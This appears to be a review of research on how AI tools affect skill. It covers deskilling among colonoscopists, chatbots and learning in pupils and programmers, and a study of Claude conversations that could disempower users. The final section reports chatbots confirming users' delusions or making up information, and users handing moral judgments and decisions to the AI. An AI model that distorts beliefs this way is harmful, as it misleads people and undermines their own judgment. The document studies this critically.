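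The share of men among the patients rose from 38% to 45% between the two periods, which should have raised the detection rate, since men have more adenomas. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. After the researchers adjusted for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. However, they adjusted for age only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or older, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined. Zhou thinks hidden differences between the groups probably remain, and points out that the paper does not make clear whether the later patients examined without AI were selected purely by chance.

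Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed appointments for patients on the waiting list, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), suggested that the doctors might have been more rushed or tired. That is possible, but these totals leave out the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors' overall workload may have grown much less. It seems at least as likely that patients from the waiting list had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

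The size of the fall varied widely between centres:

| Centre | Before AI, unassisted | After AI, unassisted | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. *Regression to the mean* would produce this pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good autumn, partly through luck, will probably do less well in the winter even if nothing else changes. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also suggest that centres with low rates had less room to get worse. Without Centre 3, the overall rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this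 size. The pattern was similar when doctors were grouped by sex. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

The doctors found *advanced adenomas*, the larger or more abnormal ones that are closer to becoming cancer, at about the same rate in both periods (about 0.06 per examination). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. If they were overlooking more adenomas, most of these were probably small and less urgent. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

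The detection rate fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors, and adjusting for the known differences between patients did not shrink the fall. These findings are evidence of an effect of AI and justify further study, but they do not establish that AI was the cause. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classes the result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from a design that other factors could have distorted. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their own work as "hypothesis-generating" in a late 2025 reply to letters about their paper.

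### Studies that found no decline

A much longer study from Japan suggests the opposite. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed 53 doctors at one centre from 2021 to 2023. Half the examination rooms had detection software, so the doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked the doctors' results with a running total, in which a lasting improvement or decline appears as a change of slope.

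Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived improved even in unassisted examinations, while those with lower initial rates improved only when the software was on. The more skilled doctors may have learned from the software's marks, while the others benefited only when the marks were there to help them.

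The main limitation is that all the doctors used the software, so nobody knows whether they would have improved as much over the three years without it. The study also took place at a single centre, excluded examinations by beginners, and had developers of the software on its team.

In the Japanese data, doctors found more cancers and more high-grade adenomas, the most abnormal kind, in the group without AI. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggested that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group gave the figures as 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it for invasive cancer, and 4.6% and 3.0% for high-grade adenomas.

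These percentages probably exaggerate the gap. Each group had 2,356 patients, so the 31 cancers in the group without AI amount to 1.3% of patients, not 1.8%. The percentages are more likely shares of all the growths found, and finding many extra tiny growths with AI lowers the share that are serious even if the number of serious ones stays the same. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, which is a small difference. The difference in cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss.

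Okumura's group replied that the cancers averaged about two centimetres, too large for the software to make much difference, so the two groups of patients had probably differed in some way that the matching didn't account for. This is a reasonable explanation for the cancers, but it also weakens the study's main result, because if the matching could leave a difference that large, it could also have left one that hid a modest decline in skill.

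A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed the same 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after their use of AI. Together they performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Seven were relatively inexperienced, having previously done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, because Norway's national registry records this without waiting for laboratory results.

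| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the clinic removed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group's detection rate between the first phase and the last. Three of the experienced doctors got better and three got worse.

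This is the best evidence so far against a lasting loss, but it does not directly contradict the Polish result. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger while doctors are using AI and fade after they stop. Their measure also excludes the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because some disliked it and paid it little attention. If so, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

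The results also do not rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase; one did only 14.

Beginners might never learn to search for polyps if software always points them out. Orzeszko and colleagues studied six new doctors in Poland, three trained with AI and three without, and compared the first 1,000 unassisted examinations each performed after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook, more often (12.5% against 7.1%).

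The researchers think the software worked somewhat like a mentor, repeatedly drawing the trainees' attention to suspicious patches. Even the false alarms made them look closely. That would be the opposite of never-skilling. But the study had only three doctors in each group, despite covering 6,000 patients, and detection rates vary widely between doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a range of 14% to 36% among trainees. One talented doctor in the AI group could account for much of the five-point difference. The trainees also had various mentors, who may have mattered more than the software.

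Okumura's group also cite a retrospective study by Takasu and colleagues (2025) on the benefits and drawbacks of introducing AI. They consider it alongside the two Polish studies and conclude that the research varies too much in length, participants and method to settle the question.

### Could the control groups have got worse?

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a decline in doctors' unassisted performance might also have made AI look more useful than it is. In a randomised trial, researchers compare examinations with AI to a control group without it, which they treat as normal practice. But if the same doctors do both, and using AI makes them less careful when they work without it, the control examinations will be worse than normal practice was before AI.

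In the Polish centres that winter, the detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, a difference of 2.9 points. The rate with AI was still 3.1 points lower than the rate the previous autumn.

This could explain why trials tend to report a benefit while many observational studies do not. But Zhou objects that nobody can tell without checking each trial, in particular whether the doctors in its control group had used AI. The decline would also have to begin quickly, at least in trials where the doctors had never used the software before. The gap between trials and ordinary practice could also have other causes. For example, doctors who know researchers are watching may pay more attention to the software's marks.

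The Norwegian trial avoids the problem because Pedersen and colleagues measured the doctors before any of them had used AI in the study. The inexperienced doctors still improved by nearly eight points when they got it. Some of that gain may come from growing experience, but none of it can come from a worsened control group. The experienced doctors showed no benefit. In future trials, researchers could easily check for the effect by recording a few months of results before they switch the software on.

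### Lost skill or changed habits

If AI did cause the fall in Poland, the doctors may only have changed their habits, as Osmani suggested. Three months is a short time for someone with 28 years' experience to lose a skill, and the study's design meant that the doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. They may have been as able as ever to recognise an adenoma but searched less actively for one.

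An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) suggests how this might happen. Doctors watched colonoscopy videos with and without detection software, and their eyes travelled a shorter distance across the picture when the software was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, note in a letter to the journal about the Polish study that the doctors also mistook normal bowel lining for polyps more often with the software on. They interpret the result as doctors waiting for the software to draw a box instead of searching the whole screen. If a doctor kept this habit when working without AI, no box would appear, and the doctor would miss small adenomas near the edge of the picture.

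The experiment compared eye movements with and without the software, but not after months of use, so the carry-over remains a guess. Shorter eye movements are not necessarily worse, since a doctor who relies on the software to cover the edges can look more closely at the centre. But a habit would fit the results from both countries, because it could appear within weeks in doctors who expect the software back soon and disappear in doctors who know it has gone. Pilots who let their attention drift while the computer navigated had a similar problem, although their errors followed many years of automated flight.

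van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, argue that critics are wrong to treat the change simply as a loss. They call it skill reallocation. When software reliably spots polyps, doctors practise spotting less and can attend to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel, including its blind spots, judging which growths matter, and deciding what to do next. On this view, the shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is absent or misleading.

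This is a sensible account of what could happen, and the trade would be worthwhile if doctors used the freed attention well. But the Polish data don't support van de Sande and colleagues' further claim that Budzyń and colleagues show reallocation "is already happening". Budzyń and colleagues measured a decline in one part of the work and did not measure how thoroughly the doctors exposed the lining or how well they judged what they found. If the doctors had been exposing more of the bowel, they should have found more adenomas with the AI on than they had found alone in the autumn, and they did not. To show reallocation rather than loss, researchers would have to find the part of the work that improved.

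### Practising with the AI off

Researchers who disagree about the cause largely agree on the precautions. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule *AI-off practice*, periods of routine work or simulation without the software, so that doctors can still detect polyps on their own. Levartovsky and Kopylov want the same for trainees, along with formal tests of competence and teaching on the flat growths that software may not help with. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), a position statement of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, recommends that doctors become competent in standard endoscopy before they adopt AI, and that clinics monitor performance continuously afterwards.

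The case for this practice is strongest if doctors will sometimes have to work without the AI. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives the example of a cyberattack that disables the software. Doctors also need to search for themselves when the software is running but misses something.

Practising on real patients with the AI off can harm them if the software would have helped. In Norway, that harm would have been close to zero for patients of experienced doctors. It could be substantial for patients of inexperienced doctors, who found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 39.5% of patients with AI and in 31.9% before they had it. Trainees probably benefit most from practising without AI, but their patients are also at the greatest risk, so simulation or close supervision is more attractive for them.

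It is harder to say how many patients would be harmed, because nobody knows how much the extra detections help prevent cancer. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a 2026 randomised trial at centres with high detection rates, found that the additional adenomas detected with AI were mostly tiny, and that doctors found about as many advanced ones without it. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a large analysis of US health records. *Interval cancers*, which appear between one colonoscopy and the next, were nearly half as common with AI as in earlier practice. But that difference also reflects any other improvements in equipment and technique since then.

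van de Sande and colleagues also propose that hospitals audit performance with AI and without it as separate figures, since a combined figure could hide a fall in unassisted detection. Henry and East supply another reason. They argue that the adenoma detection rate has predicted cancer because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. Software can raise the rate by marking tiny adenomas already on the screen, without making the inspection any more careful. A doctor with a rate of 35% with AI may therefore be less thorough than one who reaches 35% alone, and only the unassisted figure is comparable with the older research on cancer risk.

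Separate audits would work better for whole clinics than for individual doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 820 unassisted examinations before the software arrived and another 820 afterwards. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 76 each in total over both periods. A clinic could pool its doctors' results, but it would then struggle to identify a doctor who had stopped searching. Testing doctors on recorded examinations in which experts had already located every polyp would be much faster, but it would show only whether they recognise polyps on the screen, not whether they steer the camera well enough to bring hidden ones into view.

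## Pupils and programmers who learn with AI

The Polish trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI still had to steer the camera, search the lining and decide what each marked patch was. A chatbot can leave a learner with much less to do. A pupil can paste an algebra problem into one and hand in the worked solution, and the teacher cannot tell from the page whether the pupil could have written it or never learned how (never-skilling).

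Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does a task while practising, from learning, the change that remains after a delay and in new conditions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of the evidence, explains why the two can diverge. Recalling a rule, noticing that an answer can't be right and searching for the mistake all make practice slower and more frustrating, but they make the learning last. Researchers call them *desirable difficulties*. A tool that removes them improves performance during practice but reduces learning.

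But some effort adds little to learning, such as the half hour a pupil spends trying to understand a badly worded textbook page. A clear explanation would free that time for harder problems. Whether AI helps or harms a learner should therefore depend on which effort it removes.

### Practice marks and exam marks in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty mathematics classes at a secondary school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on set exercises and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

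Only the practice period differed between classes. Some pupils had their books and notes. Others also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had a guided tutor built on the same model. The tutor's hidden instructions included the correct solution, pupils' common mistakes, and a requirement to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice mark out of 100 | Exam mark out of 100, without help |
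|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guided tutor | 65 | 32 |

The chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and the guided tutor by 127%. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% (about five marks) below the pupils who had only books, while the guided group scored almost the same as those pupils. The guided tutor therefore avoided the harm, but its pupils had learned no more than those with books, despite their higher practice marks.

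Pupils with the chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it.

The unrestricted chatbot is an awkward example of AI that works well, because it often gave wrong answers. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the chatbot was right 51% of the time when asked each of the 57 practice problems ten times. Pupils might have done badly in the exam because the chatbot had taught them mistakes.

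The researchers checked whether pupils did worse on exam problems when the chatbot tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. The chatbot's logical errors, its most common kind, made no clear difference, and its arithmetic errors made a small, uncertain one. They concluded that pupils had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. Pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?"

The study's estimates imply that pupils would still have lost about three and a half of the five marks if the chatbot had never made a mistake, but the margin of error around that figure includes zero. Comparing the chatbot with the guided tutor doesn't separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of being given answers either, because the tutor both had the right answers and withheld them from pupils.

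### When the help is always right

Two experiments from 2026 removed this ambiguity by giving people correct help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles in which people put six objects in order from five clues. The 124 participants, all American graduates, worked alone for about eight minutes, practised for 20, and then worked alone again. During practice, one group had no help. The others could press a button that revealed the correct place of one object, for a small or slightly larger points penalty. The "AI" behind the button was simulated and never made a mistake.

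All three groups improved. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order is consistent with help slowing learning, but the difference between cheap help and no help is weak evidence because it passes only a lenient statistical test. In the last phase, the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had practised without help. If the help did any harm, it slowed people's learning but did not stop it.

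*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. One group had a sidebar with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had been given the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After a series of problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning and everyone faced three more problems alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

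| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / control | Skipped: after AI / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying. As a result, the control group lost 43 people and the AI group only six, so more of the weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people using a short test that everyone took without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six but was still statistically significant, while the gap in skipping was not significant. The evidence that people solved fewer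 problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave up sooner, which rests mainly on the reading experiment.

Even the six-point gap may not reflect a loss of learning. Participants received the same pay whatever they answered, and people who have just lost an effortless source of answers may be too annoyed to try. Liu and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving the control group a sidebar that also disappeared, but it contained only worked solutions the group had already seen, so its members had little reason to miss it. A test the next day would have shown whether the gap came from annoyance or weaker skill.

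Liu and colleagues propose two other explanations. People who get answers in seconds may start to feel that ordinary effort takes too long, and people who never struggle alone may not find out what they are capable of. Both are plausible, but the experiments did not measure either.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Learning at work differs from these exercises because the learner also has a job to finish. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers use Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps Python programs do several things at once. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, but none had used Trio before.

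The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that keeps counting while other parts of the program run. Half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the library, reading code that used it, and finding faults in that code.

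The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group was not significantly faster, although all 26 of its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up the time the assistant saved them.

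The biggest gap was on the questions about finding faults, a skill that matters for reviewing code written by AI. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one in the AI group. More of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so they had to work out how the library behaved before they could continue. Working through these errors is an example of a desirable difficulty, but the experiment did not separately test whether it caused the higher scores.

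Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it check code or fix faults | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
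| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People in both the first and last rows let the AI write the code, but they differed in what they did next. Retyping the code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores, so spending longer at the keyboard did not help by itself.

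These patterns are weak evidence for advice, because the groups are tiny and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. People who ask why code works may learn more than others with any tool.

The second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much this kind of choice can distort a comparison. People who had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, and people who had asked for hints solved 76%. But the 37 people who had the AI and reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, even though neither group had used help. Leaving the AI unused can't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the people who asked for hints may have been too. The same problem affects Wu and colleagues' finding that people who spent more of the practice period reasoning alone improved more,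 while the number of requests for help made no difference.

Shen and Tamkin assigned people to the two groups at random, so their main result does not have this weakness, but it has others. The study had 52 people, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than the one it found. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it could not measure how much either group remembered a week later. The programmers were told to work as fast as possible for a fixed fee, and might have paid more attention to a library they would need again at work.

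The assistant was also an older chat model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents that write and run code themselves, because a programmer who has to compose a question at least thinks about the problem. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

### Learners who did better with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite effect with an ordinary chatbot. In the experiment, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Some students could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the others could not. All the students then took a test without AI.

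Students with access to AI scored about seven percentage points higher on an unaided test than the others, who averaged 56%. They were still about four points ahead on another unaided test a week later, though that difference could be due to chance. They also wrote slightly better essays without help. Some of the initial gain may have come from cheating, since it fell by almost half when Contractor and Reyes left out students who admitted breaking the rules. But they found no cheating on the test a week later.

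The results may differ partly because people used the AI differently. At Middlebury, 61% of the students who used AI worked mainly alongside it, typically by asking it to explain concepts, and only 9% mainly had it write for them. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% mostly asked for answers. The Middlebury students also had more reason to learn, because each correct test answer gave them another chance to win $100. Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, since the Turkish pupils still asked for answers even though their exams counted towards their grades.

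The kind of work the AI took over probably matters too. The Middlebury students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information, and the multiple-choice tests measured knowledge of the subject. In Turkey, the chatbot solved the same kind of problem that students later faced on the exam.

The Middlebury experiment also leaves out one attraction of AI, finishing sooner. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time to measure how much students learn in an hour of study. At home, a student may let ChatGPT finish an assignment in ten minutes and then stop. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions with a learning platform, by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), which suggests that this happens. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their results fell on supervised tests of what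 they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones. The study is observational, so something else may have contributed, but this difference is what one would expect if students were letting AI do their homework.

Overall, experiments lean towards a benefit. Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 other experiments and found that AI raised test scores by 0.19 standard deviations, a modest gain. That average covers everything from ordinary chatbots to carefully designed tutors, so it is a poor guide to how well any one of them works. Some failures may also have gone unpublished. Fan reports that a continuously updated analysis of AI in mathematics teaching found substantial publication bias, and that in a separate review of 56 studies, only 21% had enough participants to detect the effects they were looking for.

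### Support workers during outages

Workers may also learn from AI without setting out to. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support workers whose AI assistant suggested replies during live chats. According to Shen and Tamkin, workers resolved 15% more issues on average with the assistant, and the least experienced and least skilled gained most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that during outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than before they had it.

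If the workers had only been copying, their speed should have fallen back to where it started. The assistant had likely passed on the methods of more capable workers, an explanation described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. A new employee who reads hundreds of good replies before sending them sees how an expert handles an angry customer or an unclear complaint, and soon meets the same situations again. By contrast, the pupils in Turkey had only one practice period on each topic.

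This is the best evidence against the assumption that people who work with AI can't learn the job. It covers only speed, and a worker can be quick without being able to solve an unusual problem. New workers also get faster with ordinary experience, so a comparison with their earlier speed has to allow for that.

Not all beginners benefit like this. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which patent lawyers drafted documents with AI and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used the AI did better than colleagues who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, which Autor and colleagues take as a sign that some had learned from the AI and others had let it do the work. Experienced lawyers may benefit more consistently because they are better able to see why a draft is good.

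### Practice records from 10,419 programmers

Yao's own research follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. The website does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practised: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick corrections after a failure.

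Among 5,283 users with no known link to two international contests that ban AI, those who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved less. Each standard deviation increase in the pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300. Among 1,407 users who had reached the contests, Yao found no clear relationship. At one of the contests, competitors who had started in the AI era and moved further towards the pattern were on teams with higher scores, but this result comes from only 67 people and could be due to chance.

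Yao suggests that the contests' qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, exclude people who let it do their practice and admit those who use it to practise better. This fits the experiments, but nobody assigned these programmers to use or avoid AI, and Yao calls the difference between the two groups suggestive. Part of that difference may exist because more of the contestants stopped practising on the website and dropped out of the analysis.

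The pattern may not even reflect AI use. Practice habits did not change abruptly when ChatGPT appeared. The difference between newer and older users was largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest, where the AI of the time would have been most useful. Yao accepts that a gradual change in how people practise could explain this. The ratings may also be distorted, because they come from unsupervised contests in which people could have used AI. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI slows learning, even though it covers more people and more years than any of the experiments.

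### Tools that leave the work to the learner

These cases differ most clearly in whether the learner still does the part of the task they need to learn. Yao cites Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. A chess computer is much stronger than most people who use it, but in training it acts as the opponent, and the player still has to find the moves. Similarly, Fan describes an experiment in which 968 people practised writing empathetic messages. The AI assessed their attempts and advised them, and they improved substantially.

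Guided tutors are chatbots designed around this division of work. The Turkish experiment showed only that such a tutor could avoid harm, but later studies are more encouraging. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain in learning among 4,768 students whose teachers had designed AI tools for their own courses. The researchers counted only courses with exams where students verifiably could not use AI. They also excluded two teachers who had not properly carried out their plans, so a university that asked every teacher to do the same might see a smaller gain. In *StudentBench* (2026), people preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones.

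A good tutor must do more than withhold answers. Fan cites a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) with 329 students, in which the AI gave some students direct advice on what to improve and others only questions to reflect on. The odds that a student revised their work were about three times higher with direct advice. Beginners often did not know what to do with the questions. A human teacher would notice a pupil who was still stuck after a second hint and try something else. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) found no earlier research on whether guided AI tutors do this.

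A more serious difficulty is that learners can switch to another chatbot. In the Turkish classrooms, two staff members made sure that pupils did not open another program, but a pupil at home who tires of hints can get the answer from a different chatbot within seconds. Liu and colleagues call guided tutors "band-aids" for this reason, and want developers to make general-purpose AI that takes account of people's long-term abilities. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, starts from the view that AI tutoring is useful only if pupils use it to reason through their mistakes.

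In surveys of American college students in science and engineering, cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

Exams without AI give students a reason to practise properly. Yao mentions a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that suggested allowing unrestricted AI on assignments in courses whose main assessment bans it. But the Turkish pupils knew that a closed-book exam would follow in the same session, and many still asked the AI for answers. They also didn't realise how little they had learned. A teacher who lets pupils practise with AI would do better to give them short unaided tests early on, so that they find out what they haven't learned while they can still change how they study.

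### What nobody has followed for years

In most of these experiments, the unaided test came minutes after practice, but Contractor and Reyes waited a week. Fan cites an experiment in which Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

None of these researchers has followed the same learners for years while recording both how they used AI and what they could do without it. A pupil who lets AI do fractions at 11 may struggle with algebra at 13, and small gaps could grow as each topic builds on the last. Or the pupil might catch up with a few weeks of revision before an important exam. The existing experiments are too short to show which is more common.

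Fan points out that AI companies can see what millions of people ask for, but not whether those people become more capable, while experiments measure capability in about 1,000 people at most. It would also be hard to keep a group of learners away from AI during a long experiment. More than 80% of Middlebury students already used AI when Contractor and Reyes began their study. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

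Fan's proposal does not need a group that doesn't use AI. Volunteers would take regular tests without AI and let researchers link the results to their AI use. The researchers would randomly vary whether the AI gave volunteers answers, hints or feedback on their own attempts. Because everyone could keep using AI, the study could continue as long as the volunteers and the company running the system were willing.

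## Personal decisions handed to chatbots

People ask chatbots how to answer a hurt message from a sister, or whether to leave a job. These questions have no agreed answers, so researchers can't measure the harm in lost exam marks, as they could for pupils who let a chatbot do their algebra. They have to find out whether the decision was still the person's own.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large-scale attempt to do this. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which gave the study access to conversations outsiders can't see but also meant that the company was helping to assess its own product.

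### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest.

A chatbot might lead someone to believe that a piece of land is degraded scrub when it is a forest with endangered species. Or the person might know the facts but come away thinking that economic needs should override the environment, which they wouldn't otherwise have thought. Or they might know the facts and want to protect the forest but, being short of time, submit a chatbot-drafted public comment that doesn't express their position.

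The person in the last case could have written the comment alone, so no skill has been lost. Sharma and colleagues also say that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered by their definition. Their concept of disempowerment is therefore closer to loss of control than to deskilling.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly could not tell whether a conversation had disempowered anyone. They instead measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether the conversation was of a kind that could disempower someone. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about their own health. The doctor could disempower the patient, but whether that happens depends on whether the doctor acts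 in the patient's best interest as the patient sees it.

### How often it happens

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as most requests for computer code, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. When people rated a sample, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of theirs. This is a lenient test for a four-level scale, because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study and are best read as rough estimates.

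| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

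Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

The rate also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. Someone who uses Claude mainly to talk about their marriage therefore faces a much higher rate than the overall figures suggest.

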